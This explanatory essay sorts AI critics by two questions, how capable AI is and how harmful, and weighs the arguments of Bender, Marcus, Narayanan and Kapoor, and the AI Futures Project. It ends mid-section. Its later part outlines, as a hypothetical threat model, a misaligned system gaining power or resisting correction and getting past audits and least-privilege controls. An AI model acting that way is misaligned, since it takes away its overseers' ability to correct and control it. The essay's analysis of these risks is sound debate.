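# How critics who say AI does not work and researchers who fear an AI catastrophe can both be partly right

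## Who the two groups of critics are and how they came apart

Public criticism of artificial intelligence (AI) comes mainly from two groups. Capability critics say AI systems do much less, or do it much less reliably, than their makers claim. Many of them regard talk of superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond any human's ability, as salesmanship. Risk researchers study or warn of catastrophic harm from advanced AI, up to human extinction, and generally think the systems are improving fast. Many people in both groups distrust the few companies that build the largest systems. They also distrust the other group, and have said so publicly since at least spring 2023.

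### Some terms, and the state of the technology

The systems in dispute are mostly language models. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) defines a language model as a system trained to predict text, which means it estimates which word, or piece of a word, is likely to follow the words it is given. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini have a language model at their core, though companies now train that model further on human ratings of its answers and on problems whose solutions a computer can check. An agent is a language model with access to tools, such as a web browser or a programmer's command line, so it can carry out a task in many steps without a person approving each one. Developers and outside testers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks with a scoring rule.

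Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its makers and users intend. Strong artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do virtually everything top human experts can, including learning new tasks and working alone. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, so a permanent world dictatorship would count even if everyone survived it.

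In December 2026 the best public models work as agents for long stretches. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that these models succeed half the time on tasks with checkable answers that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. AI has also settled open problems in mathematics and computer science. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026) that Anthropic and then OpenAI had released AI-written proofs that month of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s about the limits of efficient calculation. Each proof came with a version that a computer can check. Other results are weaker. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) includes a benchmark that measures whether the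 maintainer of a software project would accept a change the model wrote, and the best score in Anthropic's own comparison was 49.1%.

### Two questions and four answers

Journalists often present the AI debate as a spectrum from "doomers" to "boosters". *Doomers and boosters* (eNCA, 2026), a piece from the news agency AFP, lists people who fear AI, people who want to build it faster, and large companies that try to stay out of trouble. It has no heading for people who think AI does not work very well. *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026), a guide for the US broadcaster NPR, describes a range of competing voices instead of two sides. Its lead picture shows the computer scientist Timnit Gebru alongside the head of Anthropic, a former White House official and Steve Bannon.

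These people are better sorted by two questions than along a single line. The first is how capable AI is or will soon be, and the second is how much harm it could do. Answering the first does not settle the second. A weak system can do harm by failing, for instance by refusing a benefit to someone entitled to it, and a very strong one might turn out to be easy to control.

| | Serious harm | Little danger |
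|---|---|---|
| **Low ability** | Emily Bender, Alex Hanna, Gary Marcus | Yann LeCun (with reservations) |
| **High ability** | Daniel Kokotajlo, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio | Jensen Huang, Marc Andreessen, David Sacks |

Bender is a linguist at the University of Washington. Hanna is a sociologist and directs research at the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru founded. They co-wrote *The AI Con*. In KQED's *Beyond the AI Hype Machine*, an interview from about autumn 2025, Bender said that the technology "doesn't do what it's being sold to do". She also called doomers and boosters "two sides of the same coin", since both present AI as a single thing that is imminent and inevitable, and disagree only about how it ends. Hanna listed harms that were already happening: fake pornography of real people, automated weapons targeting in Gaza, and software that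 in effect judges students' exams.

Nothing they said in 2026 suggests that they have changed their minds. Bender's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argued that the term "artificial intelligence" has never named a coherent set of technologies, because it covers protein-structure prediction, chess programs, translation and face matching alike. On November 19, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Bender asked regulators to attend to "the real harms" to the environment, labour, education and healthcare, according to KIRO 7's *UW researcher warns AI hype masks real damage* (2026). Five days later, the notes to an episode of Bender and Hanna's podcast, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, accused leading Democrats of courting "'AI safety' grifters" (*Don't Drink the BAAJA Blast*, 2026).

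Bender sometimes rates the ability of language models very low. The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’* reports a lecture in which Bender said that when a language model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and compared it to a Magic 8 ball. The remark is arguable if it is about basic training, which rewards likely text whether or not it is true. But as a claim about how often the output is right, it does not fit models that produce long proofs which a computer then checks line by line.

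Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, belongs in the same group for different reasons. He has argued for years that language models cannot reason reliably and that making them bigger will not fix this, but he thinks other methods could produce strong AGI one day. He sees careless companies selling unreliable machines to millions of people as a reason to regulate AI now. In May 2023 he told a US Senate subcommittee that AI needs a dedicated agency and a safety review before wide release, like the one for new drugs.

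Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly. He then led the writing of *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI systems take over AI research. It has two endings, one of them fatal to humanity. His group, the AI Futures Project, now thinks AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, November 2026). Yudkowsky, whom eNCA describes as a self-taught theorist, has argued for two decades that a sufficiently powerful AI would wipe out humanity. He is much surer of this than Kokotajlo is.

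Hanna told KQED that the lead author of *AI 2027* works at OpenAI, and offered this as a sign that doomers and boosters are often the same people. But the lead author, Kokotajlo, had left OpenAI more than a year earlier. Dario Amodei is a better example of the overlap. He warns of AI's dangers and runs Anthropic, one of the companies building it, and eNCA notes that people call this hypocritical.

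The industry optimists agree with Kokotajlo that AI is or will be extremely capable, but they see little to fear in it. Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, calls Amodei's warning that AI could wipe out humanity "nonsense", according to Euronews' *Doomers vs boosters* (2026). Andreessen, a venture capitalist, and Sacks, formerly the White House's lead official on AI, oppose regulation, and their camp accuses the doomers of fronting for companies that want rules to crush their rivals. Critics of the industry raise a similar suspicion. Duran (2026), in *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, introduces an interview with Gebru by asking whether the apocalyptic storyline is a marketing scheme for seizing resources and power. Risk researchers are therefore accused of serving the AI companies both by people who want those companies reined in and by people who have invested in them.

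The remaining box is nearly empty, perhaps because people who think AI is both weak and harmless have little reason to join the argument. LeCun comes closest to fitting it. He shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Hinton and Bengio, and has spent years dismissing their warnings as overblown. He also thinks language models are a dead end on the way to human-level AI, but he expects other designs to get there, so the table lists him with reservations.

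The table uses "serious harm" too broadly. The term covers both a biased hiring program and human extinction, and Bender and Yudkowsky mean different things by it.

### The parrot paper and the departures from Google

Before 2020, the people who worried about extinction and the people who studied biased software mostly ignored one another. Their quarrel grew out of a paper that was not about extinction. Four authors submitted it in October 2020 to a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, as Sánchez García and Gasser recount in *Stochastic Parrots*. Bender and Gebru were joint first authors. Gebru and her co-author Margaret Mitchell led Google's AI ethics research team.

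"Stochastic" means governed by probability, and the parrot stands for a system that strings words together in likely ways without grasping what they mean. Bender and colleagues began, however, with environmental harm. They cited an estimate that one training procedure, which included an automated search over many designs, had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, against about 5 tonnes a year for an average person. They asked why people in the Maldives or Sudan should bear the climate effects of ever larger English models when nobody was building comparable ones in their languages. They then argued that internet text over-represents the people who write most of it, so a model trained on it absorbs their prejudices, and that nobody can check a collection too large to document. They also argued that language models do not understand language and succeed only at tasks that can be approached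 by manipulating the form of words, and that high benchmark scores can hide this.

The paper was more careful than the slogan that came from it. It acknowledged that larger models had done better on many tasks and could be adapted, with very few examples, to "apparently meaning-manipulating tasks" such as summarising. It said that models would keep growing for as long as growth improved their performance, and it did not predict that the improvement would stop.

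Google objected to the paper before it was published, and by December 2020 Gebru was no longer at the company. Google said it had accepted her resignation, but Gebru said she was fired. Fortune (2023) also called it a firing and reported that the paper contributed to the decision. Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021, and the published paper lists her as "Shmargaret Shmitchell" of "The Aether". Gebru started DAIR at the end of 2021, and Hanna left Google to join it in 2022. So before ChatGPT existed, several of the best-known capability critics already had first-hand reasons to doubt AI companies' claims of good intentions.

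### The pause letter and the extinction statement

ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and four months later the risk researchers had the public's attention. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated March 22, called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It gathered 31,810 signatures, including those of Elon Musk and Marcus. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* noted that some early signatures were fake, including LeCun's. The letter supported its opening claim, that AI poses profound risks, with a note that cited the parrot paper first and also cited Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, the book that had done the most to make AI takeover a respectable academic subject.

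The four authors criticised the letter in a reply on March 31. They agreed with some of its recommendations, such as marking synthetic media so that people can tell it from real media, but said that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these, as *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* reported. DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* attributed the harm to the acts of people and corporations that deploy automated systems, and called for transparency, accountability and protection against exploitative labour practices. Mitchell raised a more practical objection in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, saying it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. Mitchell added that ignoring the harms already under way was "a privilege that some of us don't have".

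The two documents overlap a good deal. The Future of Life Institute's letter also called for new regulators, independent audits and legal liability for harm, and it mentioned propaganda and lost jobs before "nonhuman minds". The reply objected mainly to the story surrounding the proposals, which treated the machines as the danger and took their power for granted. Yudkowsky, by contrast, declined to sign the letter, writing in *Time* magazine that it understated the danger and that a six-month pause was too little.

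On May 30, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) presented a much shorter statement, a single sentence holding that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but no leader of Meta did. The release said that harms people already felt also needed attention, but the sentence itself did not mention them. Either group could see the list of signatories as evidence that it had been right. A risk researcher could point out that the people building AI now admitted the danger, and a capability critic could answer that the companies selling it were advertising the strength of their product.

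In late 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the US Senate majority leader, asked the guests at one of his AI forums for their "p(doom)", their personal probability that AI ends in disaster. Bender and Hanna open their book with this scene as an example of asking the wrong question.

### Why "ethics versus safety" is a different division

Many accounts of these events describe a fight between AI ethics and AI safety. AI ethics research focuses on present harms of AI such as bias, surveillance and labour abuse, while AI safety research focuses on making AI systems behave as intended and preventing severe harm from capable ones. In *AI Risks*, Schneier and Sanders (2023) contrasted "doomsayers" such as Hinton and Bengio with "reformers" such as Safiya Umoja Noble, Rumman Chowdhury and Cathy O'Neil, and sided mostly with the reformers. Their essay divides the two camps by which harms they think deserve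 attention first, and barely discusses whether AI works.

Many ethics scholars accept that AI works, and some of their complaints depend on it. In face recognition, fixing a system's failures can make its successes more harmful. Joy Buolamwini and Gebru found in their study *Gender Shades* that commercial face-analysis systems did far worse on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. An engineer can fix that failure, but the improved system is also more useful to the police of an authoritarian state. In 2023 the executive committee of FAccT, the conference that had published the parrot paper, issued a statement on harm and policy, which more than 250 members of its community signed. The statement referred to the harmful effects of AI systems "of all levels of complexity and capability", so people could sign it without calling the systems weak.

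Conversely, Marcus is a capability critic whose case against language models comes from cognitive science, and he signed the pause letter that the parrot authors attacked. Bender, Gebru and Hanna belong to both groups, and they are so prominent that people can easily mistake their low opinion of the technology for their whole field's. The four parrot authors have continued to explain the metaphor separately. Salvaggio (2026), who calls it "increasingly contested", notes that Bender and Mitchell each published an update on it this year. Mitchell's is titled *No, AI is not a stochastic parrot*.

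## The case that AI is oversold or ordinary

People who doubt the largest claims for AI hold at least two positions. Some think AI is oversold. They say the products fail, the models understand nothing, and talk of superintelligence helps the people selling AI. Others think AI is ordinary. They expect it to matter as much as electricity, but they think its effects will take decades and people will stay in charge of it. These positions are easy to confuse, but much better models would be evidence against the first and might not be against the second.

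### Products that do not work

The most concrete argument that AI is oversold concerns systems already in use. In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) claim that many AI systems that governments and companies rely on do not work. They add that most writing on AI policy, including most criticism, assumes that the systems do work. Regulators and scholars therefore ask whether a system is fair, explainable or aligned before anyone has established that it does anything useful. A product that doesn't work has no benefits to weigh against its harms, and it should not be on the market.

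"The Fallacy of AI Functionality" draws on a public database of more than 800 AI incidents and controversies. It examines the 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which the technology itself failed and did harm, and sorts them by cause. Some tasks are impossible, such as telling from a face whether someone is a criminal. Other systems were badly engineered. Idaho used a formula to set the amount of assistance for people with developmental disabilities, and its builders had to throw out two-thirds of their records because of errors. Some systems pass tests but fail in ordinary use. Google's search engine, asked what to do during a seizure, returned a list of things *not* to do. And some sellers misdescribe the product. The startup ScaleFactor advertised AI that would replace accountants, but dozens of human accountants did most of the work.

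The harm in these cases was serious. Michigan's MIDAS software falsely flagged more than 20,000 people for unemployment fraud, and one of them, Brian Russell, went bankrupt and waited two years for the state to clear him. In Britain, a testing company used voice recognition to look for people who had sat English exams for others, and classed 97% of all UK tests as suspicious. The Home Office started cancelling visas even though it had nobody who could check the results.

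Raji and colleagues apply the same reasoning to catastrophe. They call fears of losing control of AI "extremely premature", because such fears presuppose that the industry can get a system to carry out any clearly stated objective. They use Lee Vinsel's term "criti-hype" for criticism that exaggerates a technology's power in order to warn against it.

The 283 cases show that AI products fail in many ways and that the victims are often people with little power to object. They cannot show how often AI fails, because Raji and colleagues chose them for having failed. They also predate ChatGPT, and some of the systems were simple formulas. Independent tests would refute the paper's argument if they showed that most products on sale do what their sellers claim. A more capable model would not refute it by itself, because a hospital would still have to find out whether a particular product works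 on its own patients. The paper's remedies therefore include holding sellers to their claims. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can already act against misleading claims about a product without proving that the seller meant to deceive.

The inference that AI products are safe because they don't work is weaker. An AI system needs some competence to escape its owner's control, but it doesn't have to be reliable or good at the job its owner gave it. An agent that fails at half of what it tries can still do damage when it succeeds.

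Risk researchers have adopted part of the argument. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), which Yoshua Bengio chaired, reprints the list of failure types in a section on malfunctions. It adds that testers find it hard to determine whether a general-purpose system works, because some faults appear only in real use.

### Text without meaning, answers without rules

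Bender's best-known argument would apply even to a product that passed its tests. Linguists distinguish the form of language (its sounds and written marks) from its meaning, which connects form to something outside language, such as what a speaker wants to convey. A language model learns from form. Bender argues that form alone contains no record of that connection, so no amount of text can teach a model what the text means.

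Bender and the computational linguist Alexander Koller illustrated the point in 2020 with a thought experiment. Two people on separate desert islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. An octopus taps the cable and gets very good at predicting which signals follow which. Eventually it cuts one of them off and answers in that person's place. It handles small talk well because the islanders have had similar exchanges before. Then the other islander writes that an angry bear is nearby and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, which are all she has. The octopus has never encountered a bear or a stick, so it has nothing to connect the words to and cannot give useful help.

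Bender uses ELIZA, a 1966 program that turned a user's statements into questions by fixed rules, to explain why so many people feel that a chatbot understands them. Its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, was shocked when his own secretary asked him to leave the room while she used it. Readers make sense of any text by working out, by reflex, what its writer must have intended, so fluent text makes them imagine a writer even when there isn't one.

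The argument makes one claim about understanding and another about performance. The performance claim is that the octopus would fail when something new happened. Bender's article likewise says that correct translation sometimes requires understanding. To put "the police denied the protestors a permit because they feared violence" into French, a translator has to know who "they" refers to, because the French pronoun depends on it. Tests can check predictions like these, and models that settle open problems in mathematics do more with unfamiliar problems than the octopus could.

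The claim about understanding is harder to test. Bender accepts no benchmark score as proof of reasoning, because a model might reproduce patterns of words that its testers mistake for thought. She asks instead for a theory of how the system gets its right answers. Evidence about a model's inner workings could therefore count against her if it showed states that reliably track things in the world. Her premise that models learn from the form of language alone has also weakened, since developers now add images, ratings and checked answers to the training text. None of this shows that a model understands anything. But no one can use Bender's argument about meaning to predict what AI will be able to do next year.

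Marcus makes a narrower claim that is easier to test. He says neural networks, the kind of program behind language models, rely on similarity to examples they have seen and do not learn the general rule behind them. If he is right, they should do worse the less a problem resembles their training data.

Marcus (2023), in *Math is hard*, gave the example of MathGLM, a model trained on 50 million arithmetic records. It got about 85% of five-digit multiplications right, against about 5% for ChatGPT at the time, but its accuracy fell steadily as the numbers grew longer. A calculator would have scored 100% at every length because it follows a procedure for multiplying. Marcus concluded that the model had never acquired such a procedure and that models of this kind "on their own remain stuck", though a hybrid of neural networks and conventional programs might work. He and Steven Pinker had made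 nearly the same argument in the early 1990s about children learning the English past tense. They said that children may pick up irregular verbs by resemblance, but that the rule for regular verbs is abstract.

A network would refute Marcus's claim about unaided networks if it learned multiplication from examples and then correctly multiplied numbers of any length without outside tools. Today's agents can instead write and run a short program to multiply, which is roughly the hybrid of network and conventional program that Marcus recommended. Getting the right answer this way doesn't refute his claim, but it makes the claim matter less to anyone who uses or fears the whole system.

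Bender and Marcus are not close allies. Bender's article quotes Marcus's statement that the brain is "a biological computer" as an example of a metaphor that people have mistaken for a fact.

### Hype as a means to power

Bender and Hanna's larger complaint is that exaggerated claims benefit the people who make them. According to HASTAC's *CBR* (2026), which reviews the last chapter of *The AI Con*, their central claim is that talk of AI hides exploited labour and the concentration of power behind promises of efficiency and salvation. Bender's article argues that calling many unrelated programs "AI" lets a seller of hiring software, for example, benefit from how impressive chatbots seem. The label also hides workers. By one industry estimate that Bender cites, about 80% of the effort in building a machine-learning product is work on data, and much of that work is badly paid.

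The label can also hide which officials are responsible for a decision. In September 2025, Albania's prime minister announced that a chatbot named Diella would be a cabinet minister and decide public tenders, to prevent corruption. Bender argues that if those decisions need judgment, the officials elected to exercise it are avoiding that duty.

This account depends very little on AI being bad at things. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Prompt*, a piece from the Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 newsletter, Bender describes trying to dissuade people from using chatbots. The reasons include skills they will never learn, the loss of an individual voice, energy use and stolen art. Another reason, that each use strengthens the case for building another data centre, persuaded a keen user of image generators. All of these reasons would hold even if the system worked perfectly. In a series of posts, Bender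 also called the underlying method, language modelling, a useful component of many technologies and praised an automatic transcription system built by and for Māori people.

So Bender has reason to object when people describe this position as denial. *Resistance Isn't Denialism*, which she published in the Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 newsletter on January 13, 2026, opens by accusing AI boosters of a new tactic, trying to erase the work of people who are resisting "the project of 'AI'". The title makes a fair distinction, since a person can oppose a technology without denying that it works. But Bender blurs that distinction when she calls a language model's correct answers a matter of chance.

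A reviewer in The Philosophical Salon finds the same tension in *The AI Con*. The book calls the tools inherently unreliable, yet its third chapter describes film studios replacing concept artists and newsrooms sacking editors. The reviewer argues that this makes sense only if the output is good enough for the people paying for it: "If the output were truly garbage, literally nobody would want it." That goes too far, since an employer may accept worse work to save money, or may blame AI for layoffs planned for other reasons, as the reviewer acknowledges. Still, job losses to AI are poor evidence that it is useless.

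Some critics on the same side of politics think the emphasis on hype is a mistake. In *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us* they grant that there is plenty of hype, but point to people losing visas because an AI tool flagged their speech. They argue that calling AI a scam is "dangerously inadequate" for understanding what it is being used to do. Most of Bender and Hanna's account of power would hold even if models improved. It would be weaker if data workers were well paid, officials answered for automated decisions, and the benefits of AI were not concentrated in a handful of companies.

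One can also admire AI and think it is oversold. In *The AI Illusion*, Pieraccini (2026) calls language models one of the most remarkable achievements in computing, but complains that the industry makes them look more autonomous and more finished than they are. He worked on speech recognition in the 1990s and recalls promising then that natural conversation with machines was a few years away. In a recent experiment, he gave a travel-planning task to a single agent and to several teams of agents, and the single agent did just as well with equal computing power. This modest finding covers one task and concerns only what using a team of agents adds, whereas Bender's arguments concern the whole AI enterprise.

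### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, became known for their book *AI Snake Oil*. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025, makes a different argument. It says that AI is a tool, that people can and should remain in control of it, and that doing so requires neither drastic laws nor a scientific breakthrough. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean minor. They offer this view as a description of AI today, a prediction for the foreseeable future and advice on policy.

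The prediction rests on three stages that move at different speeds. Invention produces new methods, such as language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. Diffusion spreads the products through firms, professions and daily life, and includes the slow work of reorganising jobs around them. Narayanan, in slides on the World Bank's website, gives an AI code editor as an example of a product and people making simple apps with AI as an example of early adoption. Economic effects come mostly at the end, so fast progress in a laboratory can coexist with slow change outside it.

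Two gaps separate a good model from a useful product. The first is the capability-reliability gap, the difference between what a system can do at its best and what it does dependably in use. Suppose a model completes a task on 80% of independent attempts. In five attempts it will almost certainly succeed at least once (99.97%), which is enough for an impressive demonstration, but the chance that it succeeds all five times is only 33%. Reliability is harder to sustain on long tasks. A worker who gets each step right 99% of the time and never corrects a mistake has a 37% chance of finishing a hundred-step job without error. Agents that check their own work do better than this. Still, METR's headline figure of 27 hours describes tasks that models complete half the time, and few employers would accept that success rate. In February 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor used their newsletter, AI as Normal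 Technology, to announce *Towards a science of AI agent reliability*, a paper that tries to quantify the gap.

The other gap concerns construct validity, which is how well a test measures the real-world ability it is taken to measure. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top tenth of candidates on the bar exam, the US licensing test for lawyers. Narayanan and Kapoor say in *AI as Normal Technology* that this reveals "remarkably little" about whether it could practise law. Lawyers do not spend all day answering bar exam questions, as Narayanan notes in his slides. The exam leans heavily on subject knowledge, where language models are strong, and gives little weight to practical skills, which are harder to measure in a standard test.

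Capability critics also say that flawed tests may exaggerate what AI can do. In November, Bender (2025) shared a news report on an Oxford Internet Institute study of 445 AI tests that reached this conclusion, and added that the problem had grown.

Justin Curl, Narayanan and Kapoor argue in a 2026 report for Lawfare that even a model that could do a lawyer's work might not make legal services much cheaper. These services cost a lot partly because clients can't easily judge their quality, because professional rules limit who may provide them, and because lawyers work against other lawyers. If both sides in a lawsuit can write twice as many documents, each may have twice as many to answer.

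Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. A brilliant prisoner, for example, is very capable but has little power. Warnings about superintelligence often rank species on a single scale of intelligence, with AI above humans as humans are above mice. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that nobody can define or measure such a scale, and that what matters is how much power people give to machines. They also expect AI's advantage over people to be small in many important tasks because chance limits how well anyone can do. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained teams of people with simple software, either at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

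In September of that year, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) restated the core of the argument in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. Benefits and harms arise when people deploy AI, and many steps lie between a new capability and its effect on society. People can intervene at each step. Many of the limits on what AI can do lie outside the software, in laws, budgets, and the need for experiments and other people's consent, so an AI would not remove them by improving its own design.

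They therefore favor resilience (strengthening society's ability to cope with whatever happens) over nonproliferation (restricting who can obtain powerful models). Their example is phishing. Nobody can stop a model that writes ordinary emails from writing fraudulent ones, but email filters, safer browsers and staff training can catch the fraud. Restricting access would leave AI in the hands of a few companies, and a fault in one company's model could then spread everywhere at once. They also argue that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of a belief that reasonable people reject.

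They accept that their preferred policy could do harm if they are wrong about AI. Encouraging openly available models helps if AI is a normal technology, but could release something uncontrollable if it is not.

Narayanan and Kapoor say they have tried to make predictions that could show whether AI is behaving like a normal technology, and their predictions about forecasting and persuasion do this. Beyond those, the strongest evidence against them would be rapid change in fields where mistakes have serious consequences, or an AI system that gained real power nobody had given it. Disappointing models don't support their thesis, which never required progress in the models to slow. They therefore called it strange that interest in their essay rose after OpenAI's GPT-5 fell short of many people's expectations in 2025.

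They also concede that many readers find the thesis almost tautological, and they decline to say what comes after the world they describe. That makes the position harder to refute than it should be. If AI transformed the economy in fifteen years, it isn't clear whether they would accept that they were wrong or say that a normal technology had arrived early.

### The reply from the AI Futures Project

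*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), from Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, is the longest answer. It raises six objections. A broader disagreement underlies them, since the group expects AI research done by AI to produce, within two to ten years, systems to which these calculations no longer apply. The objections are worth examining without that assumption.

The AI Futures Project says Narayanan and Kapoor judge how fast AI is spreading by its most cautious users, when the boldest set the pace. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed to prison-risk scores, where officials mostly still use decades-old statistical methods, and to a sepsis-warning tool from the medical software company Epic, which missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. The AI Futures Project replies that 76% of doctors in one survey already used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without asking their hospitals,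 and that use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. It adds that the adopters who matter most in its scenario are AI companies, governments and armed forces.

Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that using AI is different from relying on it. By August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but this use amounted to between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. A doctor who asks a chatbot to check a treatment plan still decides on the treatment. But the objection exposes a weakness in their argument, because hospital committees and regulators can slow the adoption of a product that a hospital buys but have much less control over a doctor who uses a chatbot on a phone. The essay also explicitly excludes military AI, a large omission from an argument that people will be careful.

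The AI Futures Project uses the example of driving to dispute Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about limits on the speed of AI progress. Narayanan and Kapoor say self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because developers could not safely let them learn by crashing. The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the delay reflects how inefficiently the software learned, and a better learner could be much faster. The group agrees that progress will be gradual, but argues that it could still be dangerously steep, like the slope of Mount Everest.

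A reader's comment below the piece suggests a partial defence. People may learn to drive or ride so quickly because they start with reflexes that evolved over a very long time. Narayanan and Kapoor have a better reply for other fields. An efficient learner may need fewer clinical trials, but it can't shorten a trial that follows patients for five years. Such delays make sudden change much less likely in medicine and economic policy than in mathematics or software, where a computer can run the test.

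The two sides come closest to a usable test when they argue about superintelligence. The AI Futures Project says everyone can rank Mozart against a tree shrew, even if nobody can rank him against Einstein. It sees no reason why the limits of performance should match the best humans. It suggests that in 1980 Narayanan and Kapoor would have put the limit of forecasting at the level of professional pundits, whom amateur "superforecasters" later outperformed. But it concedes that they chose forecasting well, since that skill may really be near its ceiling. Their prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform people at forecasting would still be only a partial test, because AI could prove it wrong without becoming all-powerful, or far surpass people at engineering even if it held.

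To control AI, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend audits, monitoring and the security rule of least privilege, which gives each program access only to what it needs. The AI Futures Project also supports these measures for systems about as capable as people. But it argues that using them against a much more capable system would be like relying on a good password when the Mossad is after you, and that the only real defence is to build AI whose goals don't include harming people. Narayanan and Kapoor would say that a machine becomes that powerful only if people supply it with money, access and agents. Neither essay settles whether a very capable system could acquire those things for itself, and the answer would change the mind of at least one side.

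The remaining two objections concern what governments should do when nobody knows the odds of a catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor class catastrophic misalignment as a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and research could show this. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers briefly gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth, until better measurements ruled out a collision. They say nuclear war is different because its probability reflects an unknowable future. They think estimates of AI risk have too little basis to guide policy.

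The AI Futures Project answers that forecasters disagree about nuclear war too, in one case by a factor of ten. It recalls that in early March 2020, some people didn't worry about COVID-19 because predicting a global pandemic still required unproven assumptions. It also notes that Narayanan and Kapoor take the erosion of social trust seriously, though nobody has a precise model of that either.

The AI Futures Project has the stronger argument here. The line between speculative and ordinary risks is hard to defend, and uncertainty about a danger is no reason to act as though there were none. Narayanan and Kapoor can still rely on their other argument, that acting has drawbacks. A shaky estimate may justify paying for better detection of cyberattacks when it would not justify requiring a licence to train a model. However, the AI Futures Project disputes how they describe the alternative, and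 says it does not want to ban open models while leaving the big companies alone.

Its last objection is that people should prepare even for a distant danger. Narayanan and Kapoor give no dates, so the group guesses from their comparison with industrialisation and electricity that they expect 50 to 100 normal years. Even then, it argues, people regret that earlier generations did not act sooner on the climate or on antibiotic resistance. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that planners in 1780 could not usefully have written safety rules for power stations, and that resilience is a form of preparation, though this reply works only if people can recognise the danger in time to respond.

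The argument is friendlier than the titles suggest. The AI Futures Project calls Narayanan and Kapoor "75% allies", and both sides support transparency rules, whistleblower protections and mandatory incident reporting. *AI is Not Normal Technology* is more critical. It accepts what the pair say about benchmarks, reliability and slow adoption, but objects that they use these points to play down how much AI will matter. The objection has some force, because a technology can spread slowly and still be unprecedented.

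### Electricity or a parlour trick

Accepting Narayanan and Kapoor's view means rejecting much of Bender's. They compare AI to electricity, while Bender calls it a parlour trick. They apply their thesis to all the technologies called AI, but Bender denies that the term refers to anything coherent. Bender also directly disputes the criteria they proposed in *AI Snake Oil* for what counts as AI, such as whether a system learned its behaviour from examples or a programmer wrote it out. Bender prefers Ali Alkhatib's definition of AI as an ideological project that moves authority away from individuals and towards centralised power. Alkhatib thinks a definition based on how the software works misses the point.

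Narayanan and Kapoor advise institutions to do the hard work of adopting AI well, and they see its slow spread as time to adapt. Bender wants people to have a real option to refuse AI. She compares it to plastic, which people can hardly avoid now because nobody resisted it early enough, so on her view AI's slow spread is a chance to stop it.

Narayanan and Kapoor see the future of work very differently from Bender. They expect controlling AI to become a growing part of people's jobs, and they take this as a sign that people will still be in charge. Bender describes translators who lost their usual work after ChatGPT appeared and received offers to correct machine translations instead. Those translators are also controlling an AI system, but the work pays less than translating from scratch and is not enough easier to make up for the lower pay.

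## The case that AI could cause a catastrophe

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep supervising AI for decades, but risk researchers fear that it will become too capable to supervise. Their usual argument has four premises.

| Premise | Does it depend on very capable AI? |
|---|---|
| Companies will build much more capable systems. | Yes. It is a claim about how capable AI will become. |
| Present training does not reliably give a system the aims its makers intend. | No. Researchers can test this on today's models. |
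| A capable system with the wrong aims would gain power or resist correction. | Mostly. A weak system might resist correction, but people could easily overcome it. |
| People will not stop this in time. | No. It is about companies and governments, though fast progress would give them less time. |

Small doubts about each premise add up. Someone who gives each an 80% chance, assuming the ones before it are true, should give all four together about 41%. At 50% each, the combined chance is about 6%. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, puts the chance of extinction above 90% if governments do not act forcefully. That estimate assumes the last premise, so MIRI would need to be about 97% sure of each of the other three. The title of Kraus's (2025) review of Yudkowsky's latest book expresses a common doubt about such confidence: *The Case for AI Doom Rests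 on Three Unsettled Questions*.

### Companies will build much more capable systems

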